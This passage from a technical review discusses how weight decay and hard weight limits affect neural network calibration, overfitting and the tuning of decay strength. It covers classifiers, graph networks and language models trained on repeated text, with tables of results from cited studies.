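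Weight decay cut the ECE by more than half on all four datasets. It also prevented many mistakes on CIFAR-10 and AG News, but it made the networks slightly less accurate on NCI1 and Covertype, by margins several times the standard error.

The NCI1 network without decay must have been badly overconfident. NCI1 has two classes, so a classifier that always gave each class a probability of 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.693. The trained network was right 81 percent of the time but had a log loss of 1.072, which is possible only if some of its mistakes were very confident.

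Fredsgaard and Schmidt also report single networks trained with the decay strength that worked best for an ensemble. That strength was slightly weaker on three of the datasets. On NCI1, raising λ from 0.00274 to 0.00316 lowered the ECE from 0.051 to 0.042 but raised the error rate from 19.28 to 20.10 percent. On Covertype, tripling λ halved the ECE from 0.006 to 0.003, while the error rate rose from 3.27 to 3.39 percent. As in the 2017 sweep, calibration was still improving at strengths where accuracy was getting worse.

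Choosing λ by log loss favours good calibration. If λ had been chosen for the lowest error rate instead, it would probably have been smaller on NCI1 and Covertype, and might have been zero.

### From the norm to the softmax

None of these experiments separates the size of the weights from the size of the logits. Truong separated them in work on grokking (generalization long after memorization) by holding the weight norm fixed and varying only a temperature.

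The table gives the results for the prime 59. The logit scale is the average length of the logit vector after division by the temperature, measured when held-out accuracy reached 90 percent.

| Weight norm | Temperature | Logit scale | Steps to 90% held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 15% higher | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 15% higher | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 15% higher | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
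| 15% higher | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Raising the temperature removed most of the extra delay while the norm stayed high. Truong estimates the reduction at 83 percent for this prime and 89 percent for the prime 97, by interpolating between such rows to the baseline logit scale.

Truong then combined four norms with three temperatures. Across the twelve combinations, the logit scale alone explained 97 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the delay, and the norm alone explained about 41 percent. Adding the norm as a second predictor alongside the logit scale raised the explained variance by only one or two percentage points. This is a correlation, because Truong measured the logit scale at the end of the delay it is meant to explain. The temperature test is stronger evidence for cause and effect, because there Truong changed the logit scale directly.

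Large logits slow learning by saturating the softmax. Once the probabilities on the training examples are close to 1, almost no gradient remains to improve the network. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability can round to exactly 1, which makes the gradient zero. This happened on 31 percent of the training examples when the norm was 25 percent above baseline.

Two further tests rule out simpler explanations. The temperature hardly changed how long the networks took to memorize the training set (175 to 200 steps for the prime 59), so it did not just speed up training. Truong also continued training from one saved state, using the same rescaling procedure to hold the norm either at its current value or 15 percent higher. Training took about 3.3 times as long at the higher norm.

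With squared-error loss, the logit scale stayed close to its baseline whatever the temperature, because the training targets fix the size of the outputs. A higher norm still lengthened the delay, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9.

The experiment supports the view that a limit on the weights affects a log-loss classifier mainly through its logits, but it provides little evidence about calibration. Sums modulo a prime have no noisy labels, so a network that has learned the rule should have a confidence near 1. Temperature had an effect in the same direction in a small transformer without normalization, but the logits varied too erratically to give a reliable percentage.

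### When restraint goes too far

Graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours, show underconfidence rather than overconfidence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, tested five designs on three collections of scientific papers linked by citations. With the best published settings, every design was underconfident on every collection.

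The gaps were large. On Cora, which has 2,708 papers in seven topics, a graph convolutional network had an accuracy of 81.4 percent and an ECE of 23.5 percent. Because the network was underconfident, its average confidence must have been around 58 percent. On Citeseer, which has six topics, a linear model called SGC had an accuracy of 72.5 percent and an ECE of 53.6 percent. Its average confidence was therefore about 19 percent, barely more than the 17 percent it would have if it gave every topic the same probability.

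Longer training turned underconfidence into overconfidence. Liu and colleagues trained a four-layer graph convolutional network on Cora with a weight decay of 0.0005 and without early stopping. Accuracy and log loss levelled off around epoch 150, when the network was still underconfident. Between epochs 200 and 300, it reached its best calibration and then became overconfident. By epoch 400, the ECE had risen to 7.8 percent, although accuracy and log loss had barely changed.

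Raising the weight decay by half, to 0.00075, prevented the late overconfidence, and the ECE stayed near its best value after reaching it. The stronger decay seems to have stopped the growth in confidence at about the right level. Hitting that level was luck, and this was one network on one small dataset.

Counting gradient steps helps explain why confidence grows slowly. Graph networks usually process the whole graph at once, so each epoch is a single step. Four hundred epochs on Cora are therefore about as many steps as one epoch on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. If training stops early, the weights have had few steps in which to grow, regardless of weight decay.

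Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, blame the decay on the last layer. They prove that in one step of gradient descent, this decay has the same effect on the updated probabilities as a temperature of

τ = 1 / (1 − ηλ)

where η is the learning rate and λ the last layer's decay. The temperature is always above 1, so decay always pushes confidence down.

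The effect in this formula has the right direction but is tiny. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, typical values for these networks, τ is 1.000005. Over 200 steps the factors multiply to only 1.001, far too little to explain a gap of 20 percentage points. Adam can make a penalty in the loss much stronger when gradients are small, but the theorem covers plain gradient descent.

A second result is more useful because it describes where training ends rather than a single step. Huang and colleagues prove that, when the features entering the last layer are held fixed, weaker decay on that layer moves the classes' optimal weight vectors further apart, or at least no closer together. Vectors that are further apart allow larger logit gaps and so higher confidence.

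In their experiments, reducing only the last layer's decay lowered the ECE of a graph attention network on Cora from 15.6 percent to about 4 percent. Across four citation datasets and two designs, it gave an ECE 24.3 percent lower on average than fitting a single temperature after training. On Cora, changing the decay of the whole network improved calibration much less and reduced accuracy. Training labels are scarce in these datasets, so the earlier layers may overfit with less decay even when the output layer has too much.

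Liu and colleagues' results suggest that weight decay only partly determines a network's confidence. With weight decay fixed at 0.0005, their network was underconfident at epoch 150 and overconfident at epoch 400. How much the weights grow depends on both the decay and the length of training.

### Are restrained networks harder to correct afterwards?

Restraining the weights is worthwhile only if it provides a benefit that fitting a temperature after training does not. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that restraint during training can do harm, because it makes fitting a temperature afterwards less effective.

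They compared ordinary log loss with three methods that discourage confident outputs: focal loss; label smoothing, which trains towards slightly softened labels; and a penalty on the sum of the absolute logits. The table gives the ECE in percent before and after fitting a temperature. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and 20 Newsgroups contains online posts sorted by topic.

| Data | Ordinary log loss | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
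|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Ordinary training was the worst on every dataset before the correction but the best on three of the four after it, although its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was negligible. Wang and colleagues conclude that the three methods make average confidence match average accuracy but make easy and hard inputs harder to tell apart.

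Suppose two networks, one with restrained weights and one without, each choose between two classes and are right on 90 percent of easy inputs and 70 percent of hard ones. The unrestrained network gives these inputs confidences of 0.99 and 0.87, both too high. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2 lowers them to 0.91 and 0.72, which are nearly right. The restrained network gives 0.85 and 0.75, so its average confidence is correct if the two kinds of input are equally common. But no single temperature corrects both confidences, because one that raises 0.85 to 0.90 also raises 0.75 to 0.80, further from the correct 0.70.

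Restraining the weights does damage by changing what the network learns, which alters the relative sizes of the logit gaps on different inputs. Smaller logits alone would not be a problem, because if restraint divided every logit by the same number, a temperature could undo it exactly.

The 2021 experiments did not vary weight decay, and the strength of each method was chosen by its ECE before the correction, so it was not necessarily the best strength for use with a temperature. In *Calibration Bottleneck*, Wang and Zhang (2024) found that weight decay, too, made networks harder to recalibrate and led to worse calibration after the correction. They also found that how well the features in each hidden layer could be recalibrated followed a U-shaped trend from the first layers to the last. Wang and Zhang blame representations that are compressed too far.

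*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that most calibration methods do not help to separate wrong predictions from right ones by their confidence, and that some make it harder. This matters to a user who sends the least confident predictions to a human reviewer, because a lower ECE does not guarantee that wrong predictions tend to get lower confidence than right ones.

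Another argument for correcting the network after training, made in *h-calibration* (2025), is that changing the training method requires retraining and usually lowers accuracy compared with a network trained for accuracy alone. Fredsgaard and Schmidt's results only partly support this for weight decay. Decay lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on NCI1 and 0.14 points on Covertype, but it reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 8.08 to 4.91 percent, which adjusting the temperature afterwards could not have done.

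Correcting confidence after training also has drawbacks. Joo and Chung note that it depends on the quality of the held-out data, and that those examples can't be used for training. Fredsgaard and Schmidt measured the effect of such a correction on ensembles of networks already trained with tuned weight decay. On CIFAR-10, one shared temperature fitted on 2,500 held-out images lowered the ensemble's ECE from 0.009 to 0.005. On NCI1, a temperature fitted on about 33 graphs raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.084, and one fitted on about 330 graphs raised it to 0.047.

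The correction is also less dependable on unfamiliar inputs. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, it improves calibration on data like the held-out set but does not by itself make a network robust to other data. Weight decay does not guarantee such robustness either, and none of the decay experiments above tested for it.

The better network can therefore depend on whether anyone will fit a temperature. With enough representative held-out data, the fair way to compare two decay strengths is to fit a temperature to each network and measure its log loss at that temperature on examples not used for the fit. A network then gains no advantage from a reduction in confidence that rescaling could have achieved just as well. If users will receive the network's probabilities uncorrected, the right measure is ordinary held-out log loss, which will often favour stronger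 decay.

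## How strong a limit prevents overfitting

Language models trained many times on the same small body of text can need 8 to 32 times the usual weight decay to avoid overfitting. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", meaning a term in the training objective that favours simpler solutions. In their closing section, they use the milder phrase "seldom valuable". In their view, decay helps by changing the course of training. The two findings are compatible because decay can reduce overfitting without acting through the penalty itself. The mechanism matters for tuning because it ties the best decay to the learning rate.

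### Does decay work through the penalty?

In their main experiment, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at three learning rates, with a weight decay of 0.01 or none. After 250 epochs they cut every learning rate to 0.001. All the runs with decay then reached the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalized loss. Their test errors still differed, and only the runs that had started with a large learning rate reached the lowest error. If decay worked only by selecting solutions with a small norm, these networks should have had the same test error.

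The proposed explanation depends on confidence during training. Without decay, the gradients fade as training confidence approaches 1, and so do the random differences between the gradients of different batches. Decay keeps training confidence lower, so this noise continues to push the weights around. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the noise steers the network, on average, towards a minimum of

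L_λ + η σ² ‖J‖²

where L_λ is the penalized loss, η is the learning rate and σ is the typical slope of the loss with respect to the logits. ‖J‖ measures how strongly the logits respond to small changes in the weights. With two classes, σ is about 0.1 at a training confidence of 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99, so σ² is 100 times as large at the lower confidence and the extra term has far more influence.

They tested this on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with nine learning rates and ten decay strengths. Combinations with the same product ηλ had similar test errors and similar ‖J‖. As the product rose, ‖J‖ kept falling, while test error first fell and then rose. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, they fixed the weight norm of a scale-invariant ResNet at 1. Test error still fell and then rose as the learning rate increased, and changes in the norm could not have caused this.

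The evidence that ‖J‖ is the cause is weaker. Larger learning rates gave a smaller ‖J‖ when the researchers evaluated a running average of the weights, but a larger ‖J‖ when they instead lowered the learning rate at the end of training.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters for close to one pass over its text. Training and held-out loss were nearly equal even without decay, so overfitting was not a concern, but a decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss. They then trained without decay but adjusted the learning rate throughout, so that its ratio to the weight norm matched the run with decay. This reproduced the whole loss curve in 32-bit arithmetic, but the runs without decay diverged in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language model training.

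These results are consistent with decay reducing overfitting. Another experiment varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million CIFAR-like images while keeping the number of training steps fixed. On the small sets, networks with decay still fitted every training image, but their test error was lower than without decay. The claim is therefore about how decay works. The language model experiments did not test repeated text.

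### Repeated text needs much more decay

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) mainly concerns diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens, but it also covers ordinary next-token models. One had 1 billion parameters and trained for 96 epochs on 1 billion tokens. Removing weight decay made its validation loss and benchmark scores much worse. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) compares weight decay strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on repeated text. The common default of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting, and results improved with each increase, so the best value could be above 0.5.

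In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested much higher values of weight decay. They trained models of four sizes on the same 200 million tokens of web text. They first fixed the decay at 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each size. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the held-out loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. They then tuned the decay as well.

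| Parameters | 150M | 300M | 600M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Best learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Best number of epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Best number of epochs at a decay of 0.1 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Tuned decay doubled the number of useful epochs at every size. The held-out loss now fell with each increase in size, closely following

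loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. The formula puts the largest model at about 3.47, compared with 3.75 for the best result at a decay of 0.1. Kim and colleagues estimate that the old recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match that model. The limit of 3.43 for very large models is less certain, because the formula has three constants fitted to four points. The largest model also had an unusual shape, with 16 layers where the 600-million-parameter model had 24, which may have contributed to its poor result at a decay of 0.1.

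The best settings for one model size did not suit the others. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's best decay, 0.8, for every size, larger models were no longer consistently better. When they used its best number of epochs, 16, for every size, the gains from larger models levelled off sooner. A developer who compares model sizes at a single decay strength could wrongly conclude that larger models are worse when data are scarce.

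They repeated the search with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The best decay rose with the number of parameters and fell with the amount of text. When both grew in proportion, the best decay stayed around 0.8 and the best number of epochs around 16.

With 300 million parameters, the best run with tuned, heavier weight decay made much slower progress at first than the best run with decay of 0.1, and overtook it only near the end. D'Angelo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their GPT-2 runs and attribute it to the size of the weights. Decay keeps the weights smaller, so each step changes their direction more. This speeds up learning but also adds noise, which keeps the loss high until the learning rate falls.

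Kim and colleagues' results show that strong decay reduces overfitting, but they don't settle the dispute over why. They tuned the learning rate at a decay of 0.1 too, so heavy decay does more than replace a larger initial learning rate. But decay also changes the ratio of learning rate to weight norm during training, and it may preserve useful noise. Training on repeated text without decay, while matching the ratio from a run with decay as D'Angelo and colleagues did for GPT-2, could test this explanation. Kim and colleagues did not run that experiment.

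### When less decay is better

An ensemble, which here averages the logits of several independently trained models, needs less weight decay per model. Kim and colleagues found that members did best with half the decay and twice the epochs of the best single model. For members with 300 million parameters, this change lowered the estimated loss of a very large ensemble from 3.34 to 3.27. Halving the decay failed to help only for the largest model trained on the smallest amount of text.

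Each member overfits more under these settings. Kim and colleagues suggest that this overfitting helps the members learn different aspects of the data. Averaging may also remove some of the members' overconfidence, because logit gaps partly cancel where the members disagree. Slightly weaker decay usually worked better for Fredsgaard and Schmidt's ensembles too.

Fresh text also reduces the need for decay. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble, with nine generated tokens for every original one. The best decay was 0.1, even though the model saw the original text 16 times. Decay also did not help when they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The large values in the table therefore apply to training from scratch on text that repeats many times.

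### The cost of each repeat

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, estimate how much overfitting each repeat causes at a given decay strength. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest formula they fitted to the held-out loss is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

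where N is the number of parameters, U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. E is the part of the loss that no amount of data or parameters removes. The next two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, and they treat repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term is the cost of repetition. It increases with model size and decreases with the amount of unique text, and P measures how prone a training recipe is to overfitting.

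Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P from 0.02305 to 0.00707, or by about 70 percent. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 250 million unique tokens, N/U is 4. Training for six epochs repeats the data five times, so the overfitting term is 4 × 5 × P, or 20P. The stronger decay lowers this term from 0.46 to 0.14. The table applies the fitted constants for all four decay strengths to this model.

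| Weight decay | Loss if repeats were new text | Overfitting term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.87 | 0.46 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.86 | 0.26 | 3.12 |
| 1.0 | 2.92 | 0.14 | 3.06 |
| 3.0 | 3.34 | 0.02 | 3.36 |

A decay of 1.0 adds 0.06 to the second column and subtracts 0.32 from the third. A decay of 3.0 removes nearly all the overfitting, but the network learns so much less that its loss is the highest of the four. When Lovelace and colleagues trained a model of this size for six epochs at a decay of 1.0, its perplexity (e raised to the loss) was 20.34. That is a loss of 3.01, close to the predicted 3.06.

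The formula also predicts that another epoch helps as long as it lowers the data term by more than P·N/U. For the same model and text, the predicted loss is lowest after about 3.5 epochs at a decay of 0.1 and about 6.7 epochs at a decay of 1.0. This near-doubling agrees with the results of Kim and colleagues.

Strong decay is worthwhile only with enough computation. For 250 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues predict that a decay of 1.0 overtakes 0.1 at about 3.2 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. They tested this by training models at each decay strength, using the model size and number of epochs that were optimal under the fuller version of their formula.

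| Unique tokens | Operations | Decay 0.1 | Decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 3 × 10^18 | 23.38 (350M, 6 epochs) | 22.93 (350M, 6 epochs) |
| 250M | 5 × 10^18 | 22.91 (700M, 5 epochs) | 21.66 (550M, 6 epochs) |
| 250M | 1 × 10^19 | 23.13 (3B, 2 epochs) | 20.34 (1B, 6 epochs) |
| 500M | 1 × 10^19 | 18.52 (700M, 5 epochs) | 18.75 (830M, 4 epochs) |
| 500M | 3 × 10^19 | 18.16 (5B, 2 epochs) | 16.63 (2.5B, 4 epochs) |

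The main entries are perplexities. In the first row, the models differ only in decay, and the difference in perplexity is small. In the third row, the gap is 2.8 points, but it doesn't show the effect of decay alone because model size and number of epochs were also chosen to suit each decay strength. With a decay of 0.1, roughly tripling the computation from the first row to the third barely improved perplexity.

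The weakly decayed models in the table become larger and repeat the data less as computation increases, and the formula explains why. Training takes about 6·N·U·(1 + R) operations, so a fixed compute budget determines N(1 + R). The overfitting term depends on R·N, which equals N(1 + R) − N. According to the formula, a larger model trained for fewer epochs therefore always overfits less for the same amount of computation, but its data term is larger.

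The best weight decay also depends on how scarce the text is. With 100 million unique tokens, a decay of 1.0 is predicted to overtake 0.5 at 1.1 × 10^18 operations. With 400 million, that is predicted to happen at 1.4 × 10^19, and a decay of 3.0 is never best within the range studied.

The one-constant overfitting term grows in proportion to R, but a more flexible version that fitted better raises R to a power of about 1.6 or 1.7. Late repeats therefore do more harm than early ones. P also depends on the training setup. It changed by only 5 percent when Lovelace and colleagues switched to text filtered for educational quality, but fitting the formula to another group's published runs gave a P of 0.0029, about an eighth as large. Anyone using the formula should fit P to a few small runs of their own.

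It is also uncertain how much strong decay harms training in a single pass. Lovelace and colleagues found that a decay of 1.0 gave a higher single-pass loss than 0.1 at every computing budget. However, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the best decay at 20 training tokens per parameter was between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model, and that it fell with longer training. The disagreement may come partly from the learning rate, which Lovelace and colleagues kept at 0.0002 in every run.

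### Comparing decay strengths between recipes

A decay of 1.0 in one recipe can be weaker than 0.1 in another, because AdamW removes the fraction ηλ of each weight per step. Without gradient updates, a weight would shrink to about 37 percent of its size in 1/(ηλ) steps. Dividing this by the number of steps per epoch gives the decay time in epochs, which is easier to compare. The table lists this time at the peak learning rate, using the batch sizes of Kim and colleagues in the top two rows and those of Lovelace and colleagues below.

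| Model and text | λ | Peak η | Steps per epoch | Epochs to shrink to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M parameters, 200M tokens | 0.1 | 0.001 | 800 | 12.5 |
| 300M parameters, 200M tokens | 1.6 | 0.003 | 800 | 0.26 |
| Any size, 250M tokens | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 3,800 | 13 |
| Any size, 250M tokens | 1.0 | 0.0002 | 3,800 | 1.3 |
| Any size, 250M tokens | 3.0 | 0.0002 | 3,800 | 0.44 |

In both recipes, the default weight decay of 0.1 acts over about 13 epochs. The best default run of the 300-million-parameter model lasted only 8 epochs, so decay had little time to limit its weights. In Kim and colleagues' four tuned models, decay acts over a quarter to half an epoch. The learning rate falls during training, so the true times are longer, but the comparison between recipes still roughly holds.

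This may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about whether small or large models need more weight decay. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that more repetition calls for more decay, especially in small models, with values up to 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters. Kim and colleagues found that large models need more. But they compared models on the same amount of text, whereas the 2026 sweep compares a 30-million-parameter model with a 370-million-parameter one at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The smaller model then has less text and, at the same batch size, fewer steps per epoch. A given λ therefore shrinks its weights less in each epoch, so it may need a larger λ to get the same effect.

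### Classifiers and hard limits

In classifiers, the weight decay that gives the lowest log loss can be too strong for the best accuracy, as it was on two of Fredsgaard and Schmidt's four datasets. D'Angelo and colleagues found that test error follows a U-shaped curve as ηλ increases, so an intermediate strength is best for accuracy, though not necessarily the one that is best for log loss.

Hard limits have sometimes improved accuracy where decay did not. Leimkuhler, Vlaar and colleagues (2021), in *Better Training using Weight-Constrained Stochastic Dynamics*, gave every weight θ its own maximum size r. They did this by pairing the weight with an auxiliary variable ξ and requiring

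θ² + ξ² = r²

The pair always lies on a circle of radius r, so θ stays between −r and r. After each update, the simplest version of the algorithm moves the pair back to the nearest point on the circle. The method can also add random noise to the updates, which helps training explore different solutions.

The first test was to separate two interleaved spirals of points with a network of 500 hidden units. Over 100 runs, a weight decay of 0.0001 kept the test loss from rising but did not improve accuracy, which suggests that it mainly limited the network's confidence. Hard limits kept the loss stable and also raised accuracy. With added noise, accuracy reached 91.7 percent, compared with 81 percent for plain gradient descent. However, the comparison with weight decay used only one decay strength, so stronger decay might have done better.

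Leimkuhler and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on only 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, and it soon classified all of them correctly. With limits of 0.05 on the first layer's weights and 0.1 on the second's, test loss stayed low throughout training, so there was no need to stop early. Test loss and accuracy were both better than with momentum gradient descent, even with weight decay, which they varied in this experiment. Gains on language were small: on two text collections, the limits lowered a small transformer's best validation loss from 4.83 to 4.81 and from 5.13 to 5.09, compared with baselines that had no weight decay.

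A very strong penalty is a poor substitute for a hard limit because it restricts the learning rate. If a penalty pulls a weight towards its target with strength k, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − ηk. When ηk exceeds 2, the weight overshoots by more than its original distance and training diverges. Leimkuhler and colleagues saw this effect in practice when they used a penalty to keep weight matrices orthogonal (all singular values equal to 1). On spiral data, the penalty worked better with smaller steps, but it never matched the hard constraint in networks with more than three hidden layers.

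These networks were small, so the results do not show that hard limits beat well-tuned decay in large ones. The repeated-text experiments used only decay, so a reasonable first limit is the norm that each weight matrix reaches in the best run with decay.

### What a lower loss says about confidence

Kim et al. and Lovelace et al. report held-out loss or perplexity and benchmark results, but they did not measure calibration. D'Angelo et al. focus on test error and training loss, and Leimkuhler et al. focus on test loss and accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from strong weight decay comes from lower confidence and how much from better predictions.

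In Kim and colleagues' runs with a fixed learning rate, benchmark error took about twice as many epochs to start rising as validation loss did. Between those points, the loss got worse while the answers got better, as in the repeated-data runs of Ni and colleagues. Heavy weight decay delayed both rises and lowered the minimum of both the loss and the error. Rescaling the logits could hardly explain the improvement on the benchmarks, so decay probably also helped the models learn better predictions. Comparing the models' losses at their fitted temperatures would show how much it helped.

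### A procedure for tuning the strength

The search needs to cover decay, learning rate and number of epochs together. Kim and colleagues restricted each to a coarse grid and improved one setting at a time. Their method, with a few additions, gives the following procedure:

1. Fix the model size, the training data and the batch size, and set aside held-out data. Decide whether the goal is a single model or an ensemble.
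2. Choose a starting point. For a language model trained from scratch with AdamW on repeated text, try a decay of 0.8 and 16 epochs if the model has about 0.75 parameters per unique token. Double the decay when this ratio doubles, up to about 3.2. If the learning rate or batch size differs greatly from those of Kim and colleagues, choose λ so that 1/(ηλ) is between a quarter and half an epoch.
3. Train the six neighbours of this setting by halving and doubling the decay, halving and doubling the number of epochs, and lowering and raising the learning rate by a factor of about three.
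4. Move to the best neighbour and repeat until no neighbour is better.
5. Try two more runs in which the learning rate and the decay change by the same factor in opposite directions. Settings with the same ηλ often perform similarly, and a search that changes only one setting at a time can miss a better combination.

Each run needs its own complete learning rate schedule, and only the final results should be compared, because runs with strong weight decay tend to catch up late. When Kim and colleagues repeated one setting with different random seeds, the loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008, so a difference of less than 0.02 between two single runs could easily be chance.

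Pilot runs can reduce the computation needed to find the best weight decay if the model and the dataset shrink by the same factor. A run with an eighth of the parameters and an eighth of the text takes about 1/64 of the computation, and the best decay should stay roughly the same. If only the model shrinks, its best decay will be too weak for the large model. The evidence for this rule covers only models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

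After a change to the setup, the search can start from an adjusted value:

| Change | Effect on the best decay |
|---|---|
| More repeats of the same data | rises |
| Larger model on the same data | rises |
| More unique data for the same model | falls |
| Larger batches, so fewer steps per epoch | probably rises |
| Ensemble instead of a single model | falls by about half |
| Mostly fresh or generated text | falls, possibly to 0.1 |

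With too little decay, training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises, and larger models do worse than smaller ones. With too much decay, there may be no visible overfitting, because training and held-out loss end up close together, but both are higher than in a run with half the decay. A fitted temperature below 1 is another sign of too much decay. In extreme cases the weights shrink to zero, as in the ResNets of Joo and Chung. Slow progress early in training is not, alone, a reason to reduce the decay.

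## Relaxing the limit as training proceeds

Early in training, a network gets many predictions wrong and should have low confidence in them. Its confidence should rise as its accuracy improves. A fixed limit tight enough for the early steps therefore leaves the network underconfident at the end, while one loose enough for the end hardly restrains the early steps. Training can instead start with a tight limit and relax it, by raising a norm limit or lowering the weight decay, though it is hard to decide when to stop relaxing it.

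### A capped logit and noisy labels

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and 10 percent of the labels are flipped at random, in the training data and the held-out data alike. A cap keeps the gap between the two logits no larger than R. The classifier has learned which label is more common for each input, so it is right on 90 percent of new examples, and it pushes every gap up to the cap. Its expected held-out log loss is

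0.9 · log(1 + e^−R) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^R)

| Cap R | Confidence | Held-out log loss | Training log loss after memorizing the flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.413 | 0.313 |
| 2.2 (log 9) | 0.900 | 0.325 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.418 | 0.018 |

The held-out loss is lowest at R = log 9, where confidence equals accuracy. Caps of 1 and 4 raise the loss by about the same amount, the first by making the model underconfident and the second by making it overconfident.

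If the classifier could not tell which training examples had flipped labels, the gap would stop growing at 2.2 even without a cap, as in the earlier example of ten identical inputs. But a large network can memorize the flipped examples. The last column gives the training loss in that case, assuming that memorizing them doesn't change the network's predictions on new inputs. Each increase in R lowers the training loss, even past the ideal point, so only the held-out loss can be used to decide when to stop relaxing the limit.

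A tight cap also weakens the incentive to memorize, because moving a flipped example from the wrong side of the cap to the right side lowers its loss by R. If the cap comes from a limit on the weights, they can still change direction, and a tight cap reduces the flipped examples' share of the gradient. At R = 1, the gradients with respect to the logit gaps have a total magnitude of 2.4 for nine correctly labelled examples, compared with 0.73 for one flipped example that the network hasn't memorized. At R = 4, the total for the nine correct examples falls to 0.16, while the flipped example's gradient rises to 0.98. The flipped example's gradient becomes the larger of the two above R = log 9, so a network that begins under a tight cap learns mostly from the correct labels first.

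The ideal cap on the gap between logits rises as the classifier becomes more accurate. For a two-class classifier with accuracy a, it is log(a/(1 − a)), which is 0.85 at 70 percent accuracy, 1.39 at 80 percent and 2.2 at 90 percent. The cap doesn't have to be exact. At 90 percent accuracy, caps of 2 and 2.5 give nearly the same loss (0.327 and 0.329). But in a ten-layer ReLU network without normalization, a limit on weight norms has to rise in small steps, because small increases change the gap a lot. Raising the limit by 8 percent in every layer increases the gap from 1 to 2.2, and raising it another 6 percent increases the gap to 4.

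The held-out labels need the same noise as the labels the classifier will encounter in use. If the held-out labels were perfectly clean, this classifier would never be wrong on them, and its held-out loss would keep falling no matter how far the cap was raised.

### Early stopping as a halted relaxation

Gradient descent from small weights already resembles a relaxation, because the weights grow gradually. Wu and colleagues, whose calibration theorem covers early stopping in logistic regression, make the comparison precise for any loss that is convex and smooth. They take the weights w_t that gradient descent reaches from zero after t steps with learning rate η. They compare these with u_λ, the weights that minimize the training loss L̂ plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖u‖², where

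λ = 1/(ηt)

As t increases, the matching penalty weakens, so each rule traces a path outwards from zero. With this λ, their inequality for early stopping becomes

L̂(w_t) + (λ/2)‖w_t − u_λ‖² ≤ L̂(u_λ) + (λ/2)‖u_λ‖²

The penalty makes the total loss curve upwards by at least λ in every direction around its minimum u_λ, which gives a second inequality:

L̂(u_λ) + (λ/2)‖u_λ‖² + (λ/2)‖w_t − u_λ‖² ≤ L̂(w_t) + (λ/2)‖w_t‖²

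Adding the two and cancelling leaves

‖w_t − u_λ‖ ≤ ‖w_t‖/√2

The angle between the two weight vectors is therefore at most 45 degrees, and the norm of w_t is between 0.585 and 3.415 times the norm of u_λ. Stopping after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 is thus roughly like halting a relaxation at λ = 0.01. In the earlier single-weight example, gradient descent reaches 4.6 after those steps, while the penalized optimum at λ = 0.01 is 3.4.

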